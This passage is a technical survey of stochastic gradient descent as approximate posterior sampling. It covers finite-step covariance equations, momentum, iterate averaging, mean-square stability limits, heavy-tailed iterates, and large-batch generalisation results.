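| Black-box variational inference | 44.7 | 478.1 | 5.74 |

Langevin dynamics samples by adding artificial Gaussian noise to every SGD step. Black-box variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior directly. The full preconditioner cuts SGD's divergence from the posterior by a factor of about 27 on wine, 94 on skin and more than 500 on protein, as one would expect if the shape of the noise is what makes SGD's distribution differ from the posterior.

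The score of 18.7 on wine is plausible for a single learning rate. Under the theory, it means that the variance of the iterates is about one thirtieth of the posterior variance in a typical (geometric mean) direction, which can happen if a few directions are much steeper than the rest. The score of 1000.9 on protein is harder to explain. Divided over eight directions, it would require variances more than a hundred orders of magnitude too small. Either the run violated the assumptions, for example by not having reached its stationary distribution, or the table reports the divergence with the two distributions swapped, which is far larger when the spread is too narrow.

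The diagonal preconditioner also did worse than a single learning rate on the skin data set. In theory this should not happen, because using the same rate for all weights is a special case of a diagonal preconditioner. Errors in the estimate of C or in the measurement could be responsible.

Mandt and colleagues say that the divergence on wine is low but not zero because of the size of the steps. The data set is small, so its posterior is broad and takes a larger learning rate to match. But the full preconditioner is proportional to B/N, which is twice as large on skin (0.041) as on wine (0.020). Their explanation works only if the gradient noise on wine is much weaker relative to the curvature than it is on skin. If C equalled H on wine, the finite steps would inflate the variance by only 2 per cent, adding about 0.001 to the divergence.

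They conclude that getting the preconditioner right matters more than the artificial noise that samplers add. Stochastic gradient Fisher scoring, which uses both, supports this. With a full preconditioner it scored 0.8, 1.3 and 0.005 on the three data sets, about the same as SGD without added noise. But Langevin dynamics, which has no preconditioner, beat single-rate SGD by wide margins on wine and protein, so added noise clearly helps when the preconditioner is missing. Langevin dynamics is slow because it samples correctly only as its learning rate goes to zero. At any fixed rate, it overestimates the posterior variance.

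Besides sampling, the Bayesian interpretation can be used to choose the strength of the penalty on a model's weights. In a classification model, Mandt and colleagues updated the weights at the constant rate from their formula and adjusted the penalty strength at a second, decreasing rate. On images of handwritten digits and on a forest-cover data set, the chosen penalties gave results similar to those from variational inference, and the method did not need a separate training run for each candidate value.

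### The exact equation for finite steps

Liu and colleagues keep the discrete steps. Each step multiplies the displacement by I − ηH and adds a kick of covariance η²C/B. Setting the covariance before the step equal to the covariance after it gives

ΣH + HΣ − ηHΣH = (η/B)C

(They write C for the noise covariance of the whole mini-batch, so their right-hand side is ηC.) The new term is the matrix form of the squared term in the one-weight recursion. The equation also holds without assuming Gaussian noise or small steps. Along a shared eigenvector, the solution is the exact one-weight formula, with 2 − ηλᵢ in place of 2.

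Small steps give a round spread when C is proportional to H, and large steps destroy that roundness. Take two weights with curvatures 1 and 19 and let C = aH. In units of a/B, the variances are:

| η | Flat direction (curvature 1) | Sharp direction (curvature 19) | Diffusion approximation, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0055 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.048 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 1 | 0.05 |

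At η = 0.1 the variance is 19 times larger in the sharp direction than in the flat one. In the flat direction it is still close to what the diffusion approximation predicts, but in the sharp direction ηλ is 1.9, close to the stability limit of 2, and the variance is 20 times the prediction. The noise floor of the loss is 9.5 in the same units, compared with 0.5 in the diffusion approximation, and nearly all of it comes from the sharp direction.

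Noise with equal variance in every direction reverses this result on the same loss. The diffusion approximation then predicts that the iterates have 19 times as much variance in the flat direction as in the sharp one. At η = 0.1 the exact variances are equal, because overshooting in the sharp direction exactly offsets the stronger pull toward the minimum.

Errors this large could not have appeared in the experiments on wine, protein and skin. If C is close to H, ηλ at the best single learning rate is below 2(B/N)D in every direction. This bound is 0.45 on wine, 0.035 on protein and 0.24 on skin, so the exact variance exceeds the diffusion prediction by at most 29, 2 and 14 per cent respectively. The good match on these data sets is therefore stronger evidence for the assumptions of a quadratic loss and constant C than for the approximation of discrete steps by continuous motion.

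Liu and colleagues tested larger learning rates in simulations with two weights, with curvatures 1 and 0.1. Under artificial isotropic noise, the exact equation matched the measured spread with no visible deviation, while the diffusion approximation always underestimated it. They then trained a linear regression on 1,000 examples with a batch size of 100, taking the noise covariance to be H/B. The exact equation was again much more accurate, but it slightly overestimated the spread, which they attribute to treating C as equal to H.

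They also corrected the best learning rate for sampling from a posterior. Their equation has no simple solution in general, but it reduces to the formula of Mandt and colleagues when the batch is a small part of the data set and ηλ is small. The correction is often modest. With curvatures 1 and 19 and a batch of one twentieth of the data, it lowers the learning rate from 0.01 to about 0.0093.

### Momentum

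Most SGD in practice uses momentum, which carries over a fraction m of the previous step into the next one:

vₜ₊₁ = m·vₜ − ηgₜ and θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + vₜ₊₁

The kick from one mini-batch moves the weights by η times the noise at once, then by mη, m²η and so on, which adds up to η/(1 − m). In the diffusion approximation, Mandt and colleagues found that momentum changes the equation for the spread only by this factor:

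ΣH + HΣ = (η/((1 − m)B)) C

With m = 0.9, the spread is ten times as large as without momentum and has the same shape. Many combinations of η, m and B therefore give the same stationary distribution, but the iterates lose correlation with their earlier positions at different rates. At a fixed η/(1 − m), raising m far enough slows this loss.

Liu and colleagues solved the discrete version as well. Along an eigenvector that C and H share, the exact variance is

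Σᵢ = ηcᵢ / (B(1 − m)λᵢ(2 − ηλᵢ/(1 + m)))

If C and H have different eigenvectors, the equation for Σ also has terms in H²Σ and ΣH² that are absent without momentum. Setting m = 0 recovers plain SGD, and letting η shrink recovers the result of Mandt and colleagues.

Momentum has a benefit that appears in the exact formula but not in the diffusion approximation. For the same bowl with curvatures 1 and 19, setting m = 0.9 and η = 0.01 keeps η/(1 − m) at 0.1. The variances are then 0.050 and 0.053 in units of a/B, so the sharp direction has only 5 per cent more variance than the flat one, compared with 19 times as much without momentum. Each step is ten times smaller and barely overshoots, while the accumulated push stays the same.

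Momentum also raises the stability limit for ηλ from 2 to 2(1 + m), which is at most 4. Liu and colleagues treat this as a necessary condition and leave the full condition open. They checked it at ηλ = 2.75, where plain SGD diverges. With artificial noise, the variance diverged as m fell towards the predicted value of 0.375, whereas the continuous theory predicts no divergence. With mini-batch noise, their predictions matched less well as the fluctuations grew.

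### Averaging the iterates

Another way to deal with the spread is to let the weights keep moving and use the average of their positions. Polyak and Juditsky proved in 1992 that this reaches the best possible rate of convergence for methods that see only stochastic gradients. In a quadratic bowl the reason takes two lines. Solve the SGD update for the current position, which gives Hθₜ = −ξₜ + (θₜ − θₜ₊₁)/η, and average both sides over T steps. The differences between successive positions cancel except at the ends:

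average of θ = −H⁻¹ · (average of ξ) + H⁻¹(θ₀ − θ_T)/(ηT)

The second term fades as T grows. The first is an average of T independent noise terms, each with covariance C/B, so the covariance of the averaged weights approaches

H⁻¹CH⁻¹ / (BT)

BT is the number of examples that SGD has processed, and the result does not depend on η. A larger learning rate spreads the iterates more widely, but their correlation with earlier positions also decays faster, so a run of the same length contains more independent positions. For one weight the two effects cancel exactly, even at large steps. Mandt and colleagues rederived the result with the diffusion approximation and showed that a preconditioner does not change it either.

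In the mean-guessing problem with η = 0.1 and B = 32, the spread is 0.0066. The average over 10,000 steps has a variance of 4/320,000, or 0.0000125, about 500 times smaller and equal to the variance of the mean of 320,000 random draws from the data. The learning rate still affects how long the averaging must last before the formula applies, because T must be much larger than 1/(ηλ) in the flattest direction. With η = 0.01 and a curvature of 0.0001, that means far more than a million steps.

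Mandt and colleagues used averaging to sample from the posterior. If the averaging window is one epoch, so that BT = N, and if C = H, the covariance of the average is H⁻¹/N, which matches the posterior's. Each pass through the data then yields one sample, without a preconditioner. Under the same assumptions, they argue that no sampler based on stochastic gradients alone can do better, because averaging the samples from a better one would beat the rate that Polyak and Juditsky proved optimal.

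The sampler works only when a single learning rate is large enough for the flattest direction to relax many times within an epoch and small enough for the sharpest one to stay stable, so N/B must be much larger than the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. Mandt and colleagues tested it on artificial regression data with 10,000 examples and 10 features, using B = 10 and η = 0.003. From random starting points, the sampler recovered the posterior covariance better than Langevin dynamics and a standard full-gradient sampler. When all three started at the posterior's peak, it settled fastest but gave slightly biased estimates of the smallest variance. The curvatures in this problem are close to 1, so an epoch covers only about three relaxation times. By their formula, the average then has roughly 68 per cent of the posterior variance.

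The running average common in image-generating diffusion models (which share only a name with the diffusion approximation) gradually forgets old weights. At each step, this exponential moving average keeps a fraction ρ of its old value and adds 1 − ρ times the current weights. Hu and colleagues computed how much this reduces the variance of a weight in a bowl of curvature h. The variance of the average, divided by the spread, is

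(1 − ρ)(1 + ρb) / ((1 + ρ)(1 − ρb)), where b = 1 − ηh

With ρ = 0.9999, a common choice, the average cuts the variance by a factor of about 1,000 if ηh = 0.1, but only by half if ηh = 0.0001. In that flat direction the weight takes 10,000 steps to relax, and the average discounts old values over the same number of steps.

Averaging the weights can remove fluctuations, but it cannot move the centre they fluctuate around. For a quadratic loss, this centre is the minimum. Hu and colleagues give an example where it is not, using the loss θ²/2 + a(sin θ − θ) with a between 0 and 1. The minimum is at 0, but the curvature is smaller just to its right than just to its left, so the weights spend more time on the right. Their stationary mean is a(1 − E[cos θ]), where E is the average over the stationary distribution. For small steps this is about aΣ/2, where Σ is the variance of θ, so the offset is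 proportional to the learning rate. With a = ½ and Σ = 0.01, the average settles near 0.0025, and a longer run does not bring it closer to 0. Reducing the offset requires a smaller learning rate or a different algorithm.

Hu and colleagues then trained an image model with 675 million parameters, using the adaptive optimiser AdamW. They scored the images with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of real ones. Evaluating the current weights instead of their moving average worsened the score by about 1.8 to 4.4 points, so the fluctuations affect image quality at this scale. Decaying the learning rate over the last 40,000 of 400,000 steps gave a score of 9.49 without averaging and 9.12 with it. Averaging at a constant learning rate gave 9.21.

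The best score at that point, 9.05, came from Schedule-Free, which keeps the learning rate constant and averages over the whole trajectory. It computes each gradient at a mixture of the average and the moving weights, so the average influences where the run goes. In the one-weight bowl, the expected loss of its average falls as 1/t. After 800,000 steps it still led the moving average (1.87 against 2.08, on a larger sample of images). The differences at 400,000 steps are small, and the three random seeds behind each score varied only the generated images, not the training. Schedule-Free also ran at four times the learning rate of the standard recipe, a rate at which ordinary AdamW became unstable and broke down after about 219,000 steps.

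## Mini-batch linear regression, where the noise changes with position

The formulas for the wine, protein and skin data assume that the gradient noise is equally strong wherever the weights are. In real regression the noise gets stronger away from the minimum, because the curvature differs from batch to batch. This hardly matters on the wine data, where the extra noise would widen the predicted spread by about 0.2 per cent if the features were Gaussian. With smaller batches, more features or larger steps, the extra noise can make the spread several times larger, and it lowers the learning rate at which the variance diverges.

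### One weight with random inputs

Take a model with one weight that predicts a label y from an input x. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and variance λ. Each label equals w*x plus label noise ε, which has variance σ² and is independent of x. (In the one-weight bowl σ² was the variance of the gradient noise, while here it is the variance of the label noise.) Every step uses B fresh examples. If θ is the distance from w*, the loss on one example is ½(θx − ε)² and its gradient is x²θ − xε. A step of SGD is then

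θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηĥ)θₜ + η · (average of xε over the batch)

where ĥ, the average of x² over the batch, is the curvature of that batch's loss. Its mean is λ, the curvature of the average loss. For Gaussian inputs its variance is 2λ²/B, so at B = 1 its standard deviation is 1.4 times its mean.

Subtracting the full gradient λθ leaves the gradient noise, which has variance

(2λ²θ² + λσ²)/B

Label noise adds the same amount to the variance of the mini-batch gradient at every position, while differences in curvature between mini-batches add an amount proportional to the squared distance from the minimum.

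The variance across many runs now follows the recursion

Vₜ₊₁ = ((1 − ηλ)² + 2η²λ²/B)Vₜ + η²λσ²/B

and setting Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ = Σ gives the exact spread:

Σ = ησ² / (B(2 − ηλ(1 + 2/B)))

The constant-noise formula has 1 in place of 1 + 2/B. With η = 0.5, λ = 1 and B = 1, the small-step formula gives a spread of 0.25σ², the constant-noise formula gives 0.33σ², and the true spread is σ². The constant-noise formula is too low because it omits the gradient noise that the spread itself creates. Label noise alone would sustain a spread of ⅓σ². That spread creates extra gradient noise, which sustains a further spread two thirds as large, and so on, for a total of ⅓σ²(1 + ⅔ + 4/9 + …) = σ².

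The series has a finite sum only if each round adds less than the one before, which requires

ηλ < 2/(1 + 2/B)

This is the mean-square stability limit, which is 0.67 for B = 1, 1 for B = 2, 1.33 for B = 4 and 1.88 for B = 32, and approaches the full-batch limit of 2 as the batch grows. Above it the variance grows exponentially, although the average position of the runs still converges to the minimum as long as ηλ is below 2. The covariance equation of Schmid and Murray includes the same effect, because its squared term averages HΣH over batches, and this average is larger than the value for the mean Hessian whenever the batches differ in curvature.

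### Many weights

With several weights and Gaussian features, Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, derived the noise covariance of one example, averaged over the stationary distribution:

C = HΣH + Tr(HΣ)H + σ²H

The last term is the label noise. In the middle term, Tr(HΣ) is the average squared prediction error that the weights' displacement causes, so displacement along one direction creates noise along all of them.

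Putting this C into the exact equation for finite steps gives the variance along the direction with curvature λᵢ:

Σᵢ = ησ² / ((1 − R)(2B − (B + 1)ηλᵢ)), where R = Σⱼ ηλⱼ/(2B − (B + 1)ηλⱼ)

R is the fraction of the noise that each round of the feedback loop returns. The variance is finite if every denominator in R is positive and R is below 1. Each denominator is smaller than 2B, so stability requires η ≤ 2B/Tr H, where Tr H is the sum of the curvatures.

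To see how the limit depends on batch size, take one direction with curvature 1 and a thousand with curvature 0.01, so that Tr H = 11:

| B | Largest stable η | Trace bound 2B/Tr H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.182 |
| 4 | 0.679 | 0.727 |
| 8 | 1.21 | 1.45 |
| 16 | 1.67 | 2.91 |
| 32 | 1.86 | 5.82 |
| 128 | 1.97 | 23.3 |
| Full batch | 2 | none |

At small B, the limit on the learning rate grows almost in proportion to B. The thousand flat directions make up ten elevenths of the trace, so they matter far more there than the steep one. A displacement along them causes prediction error on the batch, and SGD turns this error into noise along the batch's features, including in the steep direction. Averaging over more examples reduces this noise. At large B the noise is negligible, and the limit comes from overshoot along the steep direction, which averaging cannot reduce. If λ₁ is the largest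 curvature, the change happens around B = Tr H/λ₁, which is 11 here.

*Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) proves that, for general losses near a minimum, the threshold never falls as the batch grows. It explains the saturation with an equivalent process. When batches are sampled with replacement, the covariance evolves exactly as if each step used the full batch with probability 1 − 1/B and a single example with probability 1/B. At B = 32, only one step in 32 is subject to the single-example instability. The paper concludes that moderate batches bring the threshold very close to the full-batch one. This holds for the spectrum in the table, but the batch size needed depends on Tr H/λ₁. If that ratio were 1,000, a batch of 32 would allow only about 3 per cent of the full-batch learning rate.

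The same ratio explains a result that seems to contradict the table. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) find in *Momentum in large-batch training* that the largest stable rate for plain SGD is the same at all batch sizes, up to a constant factor. They assume curvatures that fall as a power law, 1/j^q with q above 1. For q = 2 the trace is only 1.6 times the largest curvature, so the limit can grow very little with batch size.

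Ziyin and colleagues saw a similar dependence on the number of weights in a small neural network. They trained two-layer networks on handwritten digits at η = 0.5 and found that the variance of the training loss exploded once the width reached 200. Dividing the learning rate by the width kept the variance roughly constant.

### What happens to the ratio rule

For the spectrum in the table, holding η/B at 0.1 gives these variances, in units of σ²:

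| η | B | Flat directions | Steep direction | Steep direction, constant noise | Small-step formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.113 | 0.125 | 0.053 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.116 | 0.154 | 0.063 | 0.05 |
| 1.6 | 16 | 0.311 | 2.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The variance in the flat directions barely changes between the first two rows, as the ratio rule requires, but it is more than twice what the small-step formula predicts. When ηλ is small in every direction, the exact result reduces to

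Σᵢ ≈ (η/B)σ² / (2 − (η/B)Tr H)

This estimate still depends on η and B only through their ratio, so scaling the learning rate with the batch size keeps the spread constant as long as ηλ stays small. But it is no longer proportional to that ratio. Halving η/B from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the estimate from 0.111σ² to 0.034σ², less than a third of its previous value.

The 1/B² term in Ziyin and colleagues' formula depends on the ratio η/B, because its factor κ contains η. They mistakenly treat the term as having no matching power of η and blame it for the failure of the ratio rule at small batches. Their explanation for large learning rates is correct. The overshoot depends on η alone, and it causes the jump in the last row.

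### The least-mean-squares filter

Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published the single-example version of this algorithm in 1960 as a way to train adaptive circuits. After each example, it moves the weights by η times the prediction error times the input. Engineers call it the least-mean-squares filter and use it for tasks such as cancelling echoes on telephone lines. Its standard stability condition is η < 2/Tr H, which is the trace bound for B = 1.

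The condition follows from one line of algebra. Without label noise, a step on an example with input x changes the squared distance to the minimum by

−η(θᵀx)²(2 − η‖x‖²)

The step brings the weights closer only if η‖x‖² is below 2, and the average of ‖x‖² is Tr H. If all inputs have the same length, ‖x‖² always equals Tr H, so the exact limit is η < 2/Tr H, regardless of how the curvature is distributed across directions.

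Colomban and colleagues use inputs of this kind, where each input lies along a single eigenvector of H and has squared length Tr H, and steep directions come up more often than flat ones. They recover the trace condition, which they attribute to a 2015 paper by Défossez and Bach. The stationary variance in their model is ησ²/(2 − ηTr H) in every direction, for any stable learning rate.

For Gaussian inputs the limit is lower, because their lengths vary and the long ones destabilize SGD disproportionately. With a thousand flat directions the lengths vary little, and the limit is 0.178 instead of 0.182. With a single weight they vary a lot, and the limit on ηλ is 0.67 instead of 2. So full-batch descent can behave the same on two data sets with the same Hessian, while SGD stays stable up to a learning rate three times as high on one as on the other.

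### Momentum and preconditioning

Momentum raises the full-batch limit on ηλ to 2(1 + m), but with small batches it lowers the limit. Feeding the position-dependent noise into the exact variance under momentum gives, for one weight,

ηλ < 2 / (1/(1 + m) + 2/(B(1 − m)))

Momentum lowers the largest stable learning rate for batches smaller than 2(1 + m)/(1 − m) and raises it for larger ones. With m = 0.9, this threshold is 38. The largest stable rate falls from 0.67 to 0.097 at B = 1 and from 1.88 to 1.74 at B = 32, but rises from 1.97 to 2.93 at B = 128.

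*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) derives both extremes for a general random curvature. When the variation between batches dominates, SGD with momentum has the same leading-order limit as plain SGD with learning rate η/(1 − m). The limit is the classical one when this variation vanishes.

Wang and colleagues also find that, in their regression problem, the largest stable η with momentum is proportional to B(1 − m) until it levels off. The effective rate η/(1 − m) can therefore keep growing with batch size long after plain SGD has reached its largest stable rate, so momentum is most useful with large batches. Nesterov's variant, which computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current weights, remains stable with even more momentum. Its largest stable η grows as B^q(1 − m), where q is the exponent of the power-law curvatures.

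The noise also undercuts preconditioning. The full preconditioner H⁻¹ makes every direction equally steep, so full-batch descent can approach the minimum equally fast along all of them. But it also raises the trace to the number of weights D. Ziyin and colleagues' formula for this case then requires

η < 2B/(D + B + 1)

For the 1,001 weights in the example and B = 32, the learning rate limit with preconditioning is 0.062, so each step removes at most 6 per cent of the displacement in every direction. Plain SGD at its limit of 1.86 removes about 1.9 per cent in the flat directions, so preconditioning makes convergence in those directions about three times faster. With the full batch, the factor would be 100.

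### Fitting every example exactly

Without label noise, the model interpolates the data and σ² = 0, so the spread is zero at any batch size and any learning rate below the stability limit. Above the limit the variance grows without bound, so no range of learning rates gives a finite, nonzero spread.

A model with enough weights can interpolate even noisy labels. Ziyin and colleagues studied regression with N examples and D weights, both large. When N > D, the fit absorbs a fraction D/N of the label noise, and the noise left in the residuals causes the fluctuations. When N ≤ D, the model fits the labels exactly, and the fluctuations disappear. In their experiment with 1,000 weights, η = 0.01 and B = 32, the iterates did not fluctuate while N was below 1,000, and the fluctuations grew gradually as N rose above it. Treating C as equal to H wrongly predicted fluctuations for N below 1,000.

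For this case they use an approximation in which the noise covariance is proportional to the training loss:

C ≈ 2L(θ)H

(minus a term that matters little when there are many weights). The approximation assumes that all examples have nearly the same loss. It fails for a single Gaussian input, where it predicts no position-dependent noise and gives a limit on ηλ of 2 instead of 0.67.

With a quadratic penalty on the weights, the gradient noise no longer vanishes at the minimum, even when the labels are clean. The penalty moves the minimum away from the point that fits every example, so the examples' gradients differ there. Ziyin and colleagues solved this case too, and found that with a large learning rate the best penalty can be negative. They interpret this as SGD already regularising too strongly, which the negative penalty offsets.

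For one weight, the stability limit gives a more direct reason to use a negative penalty. A negative penalty lowers the curvature, so with λ = 1, B = 32 and η = 1.9, just above the limit of 1.88, the variance is finite only if the penalty is below about −0.011. They also found that a negative penalty worked best for a logistic regression on handwritten digits, with η = 1.5 and B = 32.

### Typical runs and the variance

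The variance can diverge even though almost every run settles around the minimum. Suppose there is one weight, with B = 1 and ηλ = 1, above the mean-square limit of 0.67. Ignoring label noise, about 84 per cent of inputs bring the weight closer to the minimum. The other 16 per cent, those with x² above 2λ, push it farther away. An input three standard deviations from zero multiplies the distance by eight.

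The squared distance doubles at each step on average. But the distance in a typical run depends on the average logarithm of the random factors that multiply it at each step. That average is −0.42 here, so the distance typically shrinks by about a third per step. After 20 steps, a typical run is at roughly 0.02 per cent of its starting distance, while the mean squared distance across runs is about a million times its starting value, nearly all of it due to extremely rare runs.

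There are therefore two stability limits. The variance is finite while the average of (1 − ηĥ)² is below 1. Typical runs settle into a stationary distribution as long as the average of log|1 − ηĥ|, the Lyapunov exponent of the recursion, is negative. For B = 1, this exponent changes sign at ηλ ≈ 2.42, above the full-batch limit of 2. Schmid and Murray draw the same distinction for SGD near a minimum, where the variance diverges past the mean-square threshold but typical runs can stay bounded up to a higher Lyapunov threshold.

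Under interpolation, when the learning rate is between the two limits, the variance across runs grows without bound, yet each run converges to the minimum with probability one. A neural network's loss is roughly quadratic only near the minimum, so a rare excursion could carry the weights out of that region before they return.

### Power-law tails

The rare excursions leave a mark on the stationary distribution. In 1973 Harry Kesten proved a general theorem about recursions that multiply by a random factor and then add a random term. For one weight, it applies if the Lyapunov exponent is negative and some positive number α solves

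E|1 − ηĥ|^α = 1

where E is the average over batches. Under mild further conditions, the probability of finding the weight farther than t from the minimum then falls as 1/t^α for large t. To see where α comes from, ignore the label noise. Each step multiplies the average of |θ|^p by E|1 − ηĥ|^p. Averages of lower powers than α therefore settle, and those of higher powers diverge. The variance is the case p = 2, so it is finite exactly when α is above 2.

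Solving the equation numerically for one Gaussian input and B = 1 gives the last column of this table:

| ηλ | Mean squared distance, factor per step | Typical distance, factor per step | Tail exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 2.9 |
| 0.67 | 1 | 0.61 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| 2.42 | 13.7 | 1 | 0 |

At ηλ = 0.5, where the spread is σ², a position ten times as far out is about 800 times as rare. For a Gaussian it would be many orders of magnitude rarer still. The fourth moment is infinite, so a few outliers dominate an estimate of the variance from a finite number of runs and make it unreliable. Above ηλ = 0.67, the estimate never converges as runs are added.

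Ziyin and colleagues proposed a simple approximation for one weight:

α ≈ 2B/(ηλ) − B

The approximation gives α = 3 at ηλ = 0.5 and α = 1 at ηλ = 1, close to the exact values. It comes from assuming that the distribution is a Student t-distribution and matching its variance to the exact spread, so it is exact at α = 2. With η = 0.01, λ = 1 and B = 32, it gives α above 6,000, and no experiment could distinguish such a tail from a Gaussian one.

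Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so at every learning rate some batches amplify the displacement, and its distribution has a power-law tail. With a finite training set, the batch curvature has a maximum. For one weight, if η times that maximum is below 2 and no batch has zero curvature, every step contracts and the weight stays within a bounded region.

Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, proved the corresponding results for D weights with independent Gaussian features of equal variance λ. The variance is infinite above

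η = 2B/(λ(D + B + 1))

which agrees with the formula of Ziyin and colleagues for equal curvatures. Between this value and a higher one, the iterates still converge to a stationary distribution, with α below 2. Beyond the higher value, nothing guarantees convergence. They also proved that the exponent falls as the number of weights grows. As long as α is at least 1, it also falls when the learning rate or the curvature rises and when the batch shrinks.

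### Measuring the tails

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues tested the theory on a generated regression data set with 100 features. They ran SGD from 1,600 starting points for each combination of η, from 0.02 to 0.2, and B, from 1 to 20. By their formula, the variance becomes infinite at η = 0.02 for B = 1 and at η = 0.33 for B = 20, so the experiments should cover both finite and infinite variance.

The measured exponent closely tracked the ratio η/B, falling as η rose or B shrank. For large η/B it fell below 1, where the stationary distribution does not even have a mean. With RMSProp, an adaptive variant, in place of SGD, nearly all the estimates were around 2.

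An estimate of 2 does not show that the iterates were Gaussian, because the estimator works on averages of the iterates, and those averages approach a Gaussian whenever α is above 2. The experiments can therefore detect infinite variance but not a tail exponent of 3.

The same group then measured tails in neural networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images. In fully connected networks, the estimated exponent correlated well with η/B in every layer. In an 11-layer convolutional network, it correlated well in the middle layers, but several other layers looked Gaussian. Training thousands of networks for each setting would have taken too much computation, so they treated the weights within a layer as independent draws from one distribution. This assumption is a weak point, because a layer whose weights have different scales can look heavy-tailed even if each weight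 has a Gaussian distribution across runs.

A diffusion with constant noise cannot reproduce these tails, because its stationary distribution is Gaussian. *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (Jiao and Keller-Ressel, 2024) studies a diffusion driven by ordinary Brownian motion, with noise that grows with the current loss. This diffusion has power-law tails, and the paper's explicit bounds on the tail exponent were usually close to the exponent measured in its SGD runs. The power-law tails contradict an earlier claim by Şimşekli and colleagues that no diffusion driven by Brownian motion could represent the heavy tails of SGD.

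The bounds are not always tight. Without a penalty, the upper bound is 1 + 2B/(ηλ₁). At B = 1, the lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by the sum of the other curvatures divided by λ₁. For the spectrum with a thousand flat directions, at η = 0.178, the upper bound is 12.2 and the lower bound is 2.2. The true exponent is 2, because the variance first diverges at this learning rate.

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2025) solves the one-weight diffusion exactly with position-dependent noise. The stationary density has a power-law tail whose exponent depends on η/B. This density exists at every learning rate, so typical runs of the diffusion never become unstable. The expected error, however, diverges when ηλ reaches B for Gaussian inputs. This gives the diffusion a mean-square limit, which it lacked with constant noise,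 but the limiting value of ηλ is wrong. It is 1 instead of 0.67 at B = 1, and 32 instead of 1.88 at B = 32.

### Heavy-tailed gradients and the Gaussian question

In the regressions above, the labels and inputs have light tails, and the heavy tails come from repeated multiplication at a constant learning rate. This mechanism has long been familiar in the study of time series. Głowacki, Kulik and Soulier (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with mini-batching and infinite variance*, distinguish it from heavy tails in the data. In their example, the label noise has a finite mean and infinite variance, so the expected squared loss is infinite. The expected gradient is still finite, so SGD has a well-defined target.

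When the heavy tails come from repeated multiplication, a larger batch raises α and can make the variance finite. When the gradient noise itself has an exponent α between 1 and 2, averaging over the batch leaves α unchanged and shrinks only the scale of the noise, by a factor of B^(1 − 1/α). For α = 1.5, halving the noise takes a batch eight times as large, compared with four times when the variance is finite. Głowacki and colleagues prove that in this second case the distance to the minimum is of order (η/B)^(1 − 1/α), with an exponent below the usual ½, up to slowly varying factors and provided that η/B shrinks during training.

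Researchers disagree about whether gradient noise in neural networks has heavy tails. In 2019 Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban reported that it does, and Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues cite follow-up studies that confirmed this. The original measurement assumed the same noise distribution for every weight. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama objected that it pooled the noise of different weights within one batch, and argued that the noise across batches is close to Gaussian. On a finite training set, the noise at any fixed weights has finite variance because there are only finitely many batches. Głowacki and colleagues therefore consider only a stream of fresh data and say it is unclear what heavy tails would mean otherwise. With a fixed data set, the question is how heavy-tailed the noise looks over the range that training explores.

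The exact spread and the mean-square limit depend only on the means, variances and covariances of the batch curvature and the batch gradient. If these are finite, any two noise distributions that share them give the same spread and the same mean-square limit. But the tail exponent and the limit for typical runs depend on the whole distribution.

*Improved generalization by noise enhancement* (2020) combines the gradients of two batches, for example as twice the first minus the second. This leaves the average gradient unchanged and makes the noise covariance five times as large, as using a batch one fifth the size would. The two procedures would be equivalent if the noise were Gaussian, but the paper argues that they are not, because gradient noise is far from Gaussian during training unless the batches are large. In one-weight regression, they have the same spread and mean-square limit but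 different tails. The combined curvature 2ĥ₁ − ĥ₂ can be negative, and the step then pushes the weight away from the minimum at any learning rate.

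## Image classifiers trained at different learning rates and batch sizes

An image classifier can have millions of weights and many minima, and nobody can compute its stationary distribution. Researchers therefore test the ratio rule indirectly. They train the same network at different learning rates and batch sizes, then compare the learning curves, the curvature where training ends and the accuracy on new images. If only η/B matters, developers can raise the learning rate and batch size in proportion, split the larger batch across many processors and finish training sooner with the same result.

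### Large batches and sharp minima

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained six networks with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. They used batches of 256 examples in some runs and 10 per cent of the training set in the rest. They continued each run until the loss stopped improving and repeated every setting from five random starts.

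Eigenvalues of the Hessian were too expensive to compute, so they measured how sensitive the loss was to small changes in the weights. Around each solution they searched a box in which a weight w could move by at most 0.001(|w| + 1), looking for the point with the highest training loss. The last two columns give the increase, as a percentage of one plus the loss at the solution:

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Loss increase, small batch | Loss increase, large batch |
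|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Large batches did worse than small ones on test data in all six cases, though both fitted the training data almost equally well. The loss also rose 9 to 220 times as much around the large-batch solutions as around the small-batch ones, and it rose steeply in only about 5 per cent of directions. Keskar and colleagues concluded that gradient noise pushes small-batch runs out of sharp minima, while large-batch runs stay in the first one they reach. But greater sensitivity did not always mean a larger accuracy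 gap. The deep CIFAR-10 network had the most sensitive large-batch solution and lost only two points.

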